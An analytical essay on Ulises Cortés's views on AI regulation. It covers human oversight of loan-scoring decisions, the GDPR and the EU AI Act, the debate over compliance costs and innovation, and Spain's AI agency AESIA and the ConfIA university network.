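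A conscientious reviewer could increase the number of wrong decisions. In a hypothetical example, 10 out of 100 loan refusals are mistaken. The officer corrects four of them but also approves nine people whom the bank was right to refuse, so there are now 15 wrong decisions instead of 10. Applicants might still prefer this outcome, because only six people have wrongly lost a loan, but the bank has nine bad loans. Whether oversight has worked therefore depends partly on whether one counts the errors that hurt applicants, those that hurt the bank, or both.

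Warning an officer against trusting the machine could help one who relies on it too much, but it could also deepen the distrust of one who already trusts it too little. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies find that people rely too much on automated outputs, and others find that they distrust algorithms that are more accurate than human forecasters.

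Cortés and colleagues recommend better interfaces and adequate training, so that operators understand how a system works and the limits of its performance. They take this from a 2014 White House report on big data. It is sensible, but it doesn't give the officer more time or authority. Crafa and Scantamburlo, the latter a co-leader of AI4EU's observatory, tried a different kind of training in three pilot studies between June and December 2024, with a company, a group of researchers and a group of students. Participants wrote down the risk they thought most serious in an AI scenario and a recommendation for reducing it. They then read these aloud in a circle, without comment, and each chose someone else's recommendation. This may well make people more thoughtful, but noticing one wrong score in a pile of loan files is a quite different task.

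Gaube and colleagues give a better reply by dividing oversight into layers. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another studies the system's overall behaviour, often over days or weeks, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. An officer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice that G's system refuses everyone from a single district. An analyst with a few weeks of decisions could find the pattern in an afternoon and have the system retrained or withdrawn. Each layer needs somebody with clear authority. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says a company should be able to show, with more than an organisational chart, who reviews the system, what triggers an intervention and where a problem goes next.

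Cortés and colleagues did not work out any such arrangement. Their demand for human intervention throughout the life cycle is vague, but it allows the analyst a larger role than a rule that brings in a human only when a decision is due.

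## Why does he want binding rules, and how should Spain apply the AI Act?

When Cortés presented his demands in October 2019, companies could ignore most of them. The paper cites a review that had counted 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and notes that Google, IBM and Microsoft had written their own principles. Cortés and colleagues suspect that such voluntary commitments will not be enough. They don't explain why, but their YouTube example suggests that a company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to drop any principle that reduces it.

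### From voluntary codes to law

Cortés and colleagues thought more highly of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. They credited it with putting people's rights to privacy and transparency ahead of a system's performance, for instance by restricting decisions made by machines alone. But they criticized it for lacking "actionable mechanisms" to secure those rights.

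This is too strong as a description of the law. People can complain to a data protection authority or sue for compensation, and an authority can fine a large company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The criticism is fairer for automated decisions. The Court of Justice did not rule on credit scores until 2023 or on explanations until 2025, so someone whom a bank turned down in 2019 had rights but no settled way to use them.

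The paper says that fundamental rights should come before performance and profit in AI, that users should receive education, and that regulation should bind the technology "without killing innovation". It doesn't say what a new law should contain or who should enforce it.

By January 2022 Cortés was firmer. After giving a lecture in Barcelona on AI as a useful tool for democracy, he told La Vanguardia that AI could be useful if governments regulated it, but that without regulation it had so far been counterproductive. He argued that private companies were investing more than governments for the first time in human history, and that nobody should expect Google, Amazon or Facebook to build tools that don't benefit themselves. He didn't mention the AI Act in the interview, though the Commission had proposed it nine months earlier.

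The historical claim is wrong if he meant research in general, since American businesses overtook their federal government in research spending around 1980. It is much more plausible for AI, and his argument doesn't depend on it. If companies follow their interests, a legislator who wants them to behave differently has to change what is in their interest. A fine of 3% of turnover can do that, but a guideline can't. Cortés seems to have made a similar point about housing. The headline of an undated interview in Público, *Entrevista a Ulises Cortés*, quotes him as saying that AI could help to regulate housing, but that this clashes with the interests of those who finance the applications.

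One weakness is that companies lobby for their interests while legislators write the rules. A large company may even welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Governments have interests too, because they buy AI for policing, border control and welfare.

*Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024) advises Mexico to adopt laws specific to AI. It calls for systems that outsiders can audit, redress for people harmed by AI, and dissuasive penalties for privacy violations. It also recommends limits on AI in the police and the armed forces, and openness about how public bodies award AI contracts. Cortés is one of nine authors, so any single recommendation may not be his, but the programme is much more definite than the one in his 2019 paper.

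### Punishing, rewarding and teaching

One complaint in the 2019 paper seems to conflict with his support for binding rules. Cortés and colleagues write that societies emphasise punishing unethical behaviour over rewarding ethical behaviour or educating people, and they present the spread of guidelines and regulations as a result. In the next sentence they object that these initiatives are voluntary. The passage is muddled, because voluntary guidelines don't punish anyone, and taken literally it means that they want both less punishment and more law.

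Penalties and education are compatible because they can serve different groups, although the paper doesn't say this explicitly. Companies that would otherwise profit from causing harm need penalties, and education is better suited to the engineers who build a system and the people it affects. Ricaurte and colleagues recommend penalties and also ask Mexico to invest in technical education from an early age and to train lawyers and humanities graduates in AI.

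A law can also reward good conduct. The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops a system under an authority's supervision. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act, though it must still pay for any damage it does to others. Public purchasing could be a stronger reward than protection from fines. If a city bought software only from suppliers that had tested it for discrimination, those suppliers would gain customers.

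Cortés's own remarks on education are mostly about the lack of it. In the 2022 interview he called digital illiteracy obvious and growing. He said many older people in Spain have no internet access and don't know how to pay taxes, deal with a bank or complete any procedure that requires a digital identity. He described this as discrimination that society had created by failing to teach them.

Teaching is only part of the remedy for this problem. An 85-year-old with poor eyesight may never manage a banking app, however good the course. A staffed counter would help, but the AI Act doesn't require banks to keep one. That would take another binding rule, on access to services, which would have little to do with AI.

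He also asked who had benefited from keeping people ignorant of digital matters and civic values. He offered no evidence that anyone had planned this. Neglect would explain the case of older people equally well, and he said that perhaps nobody had bothered to manage the change.

He has also taken the subject to university staff abroad. CEDIA, Ecuador's university research network, held a workshop in Quito on responsible AI in academia, with Cortés as the invited expert. It covered the ethical use of AI in teaching, administrative work, and the effect of AI agents on universities. Thirteen people from member universities attended. A workshop of that size can help the participants, but it will do little to reduce illiteracy on the scale he describes unless they teach others.

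### Do the rules slow innovation?

Cortés and colleagues say that trustworthy AI does not impede innovation, provided that the new technologies don't harm society or discriminate against anyone. Because of this condition, whenever a rule stops a product, the rule's defenders can reply that the product was harmful. That makes the claim hard to disprove, and a start-up can learn little from it about its own costs.

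Ernesto Suarez Puga argues the opposite in *¿Regular para innovar?*. He is a lawyer at CaixaBank, a large Spanish bank, and teaches commercial law. In his view, the EU regulated AI out of fear without showing that existing law was inadequate. He argues that criminal law, consumer protection, privacy law and civil liability already deter the worst conduct, and that competition drives out unreliable models. The Act adds a fixed cost that keeps new firms out and protects incumbents. A company that complies can still be liable for damage, so it pays for both prevention and compensation. In return, he says, the EU offers innovators little of substance besides the sandboxes.

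Some of this rests on a misreading of the Act. For most sensitive uses, including credit scoring, the provider's own assessment is enough, but Suarez Puga writes that high-risk systems need express approval from the authorities before they go on the market. He also accuses the EU of exaggerating remote catastrophes, giving the example of a system that ends poverty by killing everyone, but the uses on the high-risk list are much more mundane.

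His faith in competition is also harder to justify in the case of the loan applicant X, because the scoring system's customer is the bank, not X. If the system wrongly refuses everyone in her district, the bank loses some interest payments and may never notice, and X cannot switch to a different scoring provider.

Liability could protect her in principle. But Suarez Puga also argues that developers should generally not have to pay for wrong predictions unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence, though he allows that this needs some nuance. His proposal would remove much of the liability that, in his view, makes the Act unnecessary. The Commission has meanwhile dropped a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims.

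The best reply to him is that the Act makes general law usable. If X sues for discrimination, she needs evidence of how the system treats people from her district. Without logs, test results and documentation, she may have none, and her right to compensation would then be of little use. Cortés and colleagues made essentially the same complaint about the GDPR.

They also make a weaker economic argument that distrust of AI could cost organisations money. María González Veracruz, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, said something similar in June 2026 when she called for competitiveness based on trust. A hospital would plausibly pay more for a system it can check, but neither she nor Cortés has offered evidence that this gain outweighs the cost of compliance.

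Suarez Puga's point about fixed costs still holds. He gives no figures, but suppose that testing and documentation cost €100,000 a year regardless of a firm's size. A company with 200 client banks pays €500 per client, and a start-up with four pays €25,000. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Most firms could probably bear that total, which is roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. However, the Commission was estimating the cost of its own proposal, and an average doesn't show how much more a start-up with four clients would pay per client.

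Researchers won't have the data to settle the dispute for some time, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. Until then, they can study only how firms prepare for the duties. The EU's decision to postpone them and extend lighter rules to somewhat larger firms suggests that legislators took the complaint about costs seriously.

### Spain's strategies and its AI agency

Cortés had a small, early part in Spanish AI policy as one of the experts who contributed to the Ministerio de Ciencia, Innovación y Universidades' *Estrategia Española de I+D+I en Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), the government's research strategy for AI. The working group began in November 2018 under the researcher Ramón López de Mántaras. Ethics came last among both the strategy's six priorities and its seven recommendations, though the text requires any AI work under the strategy to avoid bias. The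 document also recommended a national strategy that would go beyond research.

That national strategy followed in 2020, and a newer one in 2024. The BSC helps carry out the 2024 strategy. According to BOE (2026), Spain's official gazette, the centre signed an agreement with a computing foundation in Extremadura to develop the language technology business. Cortés does not appear to have commented publicly on any of the three strategies, or on how Spain should enforce the AI Act.

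The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), based in A Coruña, is largely responsible for enforcement. In April 2026 it launched a think tank, the Ideas Lab. Cortés represents the BSC on the lab's 27-member advisory committee, according to AESIA's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* (2026). Employers' associations, trade unions, consumer groups and international bodies also have seats. Members serve for one year and advise on the lab's plans, so the seat gives Cortés no say over inspections or fines. His official biography for the committee, from La Moncloa (2026), the prime minister's office, lists him as scientific coordinator of the BSC's High Performance AI group and, since 2025, of the centre's AI area.

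The committee met in Madrid on 30 June 2026. In *El Laboratorio de Ideas de la AESIA abre nuevas líneas de trabajo* (2026), the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública reports that the committee set up working groups on children and the labour market, adding to those on women and disinformation. The lab has also met groups in several cities, including secondary school pupils and older people, and taught them how to use AI safely and tell when they are dealing with it. This is close to what Cortés found missing in 2022, but it is modest for a country of nearly 50 million people.

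AESIA's president, González Veracruz, is also the secretary of state responsible for the government's AI policy. This is awkward because the Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, while ministries use AI themselves and her own department promotes the Spanish AI industry. A separate director general runs the agency from day to day, which may help. Investigating a system that the government wants to keep will be a better test of AESIA's independence.

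### ConfIA

Cortés has come closest to saying how Spain should apply the Act in his remarks on ConfIA, the university network he presides over. *Trustworthy*, an announcement from CiTIUS, the AI centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, lists the other members: centres at the universities of A Coruña, the Basque Country, Granada, Jaén, Seville and Alicante, and at the polytechnic universities of Madrid, València and Catalonia. The rectors form one committee, and representatives of the centres form another that coordinates the research.

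The announcement is mostly about research. The members want to run joint projects, win competitive funding, share infrastructure, exchange staff and train doctoral students. They promise AI that is safe, explainable and "aligned with European values", but the announcement doesn't mention the AI Act. But Cortés said the main reason for creating the network was the phase of the Act that began on 2 August 2026, Medina Cirera reported in the Catalan newspaper Ara two days later. According to the article, ConfIA will help public bodies such as the Catalan government and Barcelona's city council use AI lawfully, and will coordinate courses on the new rules. In Ara's English translation, Cortés says that universities "teach future engineers how to design responsible AI".

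Ara's description of the Act is unreliable in places. It says that member states and their companies will have to adapt their legislation from September, but the Commission's timeline contains no September date. An EU regulation also applies directly, although each country still has to appoint authorities and set penalties. The article suggests that people will now be told whenever they see AI-generated content, but the Act requires a visible notice only for deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. The article also leaves out the high-risk duties and their postponement, which matter a great deal to the public bodies that ConfIA wants to help.

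Public bodies can begin some of the work at once. If Barcelona has a chatbot built and launches it under its own name, the city counts as the provider and must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. If the city publishes AI-written text to inform the public, it must disclose this unless somebody has reviewed the text and an editor takes responsibility for it. Public bodies also need to check that they use none of the banned practices and help their staff understand AI. ConfIA's universities could easily provide that training. One of them, Universidade da Coruña, has already begun to plan something similar with the regulator, according to its *A UDC e a AESIA preparan proxectos comúns* (2026).

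The more valuable work concerns duties that don't apply yet. Using software to judge who qualifies for a welfare benefit, for example, is a high-risk use. If a council puts such a system into service in mid-2027, before the deadline, the high-risk duties may not apply to it until August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. Until then, claimants would depend mainly on older laws and on whatever the council had written into its contract. ConfIA could draft standard terms for such contracts, which might require logs, error rates for different groups of claimants and access for outside testers. Councils wouldn't be legally required to use these terms, but if one did, any supplier that wanted the contract would have to accept them.

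Shared tools might also weaken Suarez Puga's objection. If the ten centres developed tests for bias and made them freely available, small firms would not have to pay for their own. The network plans to share infrastructure and work with companies, which could include offering such tests, though its founders have not promised this.

In the 2022 interview, Cortés doubted that values can be taught to people over 20. This conflicts with his hopes for ConfIA's students, most of whom will be about that age or older. But perhaps engineers can learn to document a data set or design an override without changing their values. Teaching those skills is a lower aim than the ethical culture he wanted in 2019, but a university has a fair chance of achieving it.

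ConfIA will also have to manage a conflict of interest. Its members build AI systems, seek money from companies and compete for public grants, and they propose to advise the administrations that may buy those systems or award those grants. At least seven members of the Ideas Lab's advisory committee, including Cortés and the chair, work at ConfIA universities, so many of the same people will also advise the regulator. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a country with few AI experts. A simple precaution would be to bar any centre from advising a public body on a system that the centre helped to build or that one of its funders sells.
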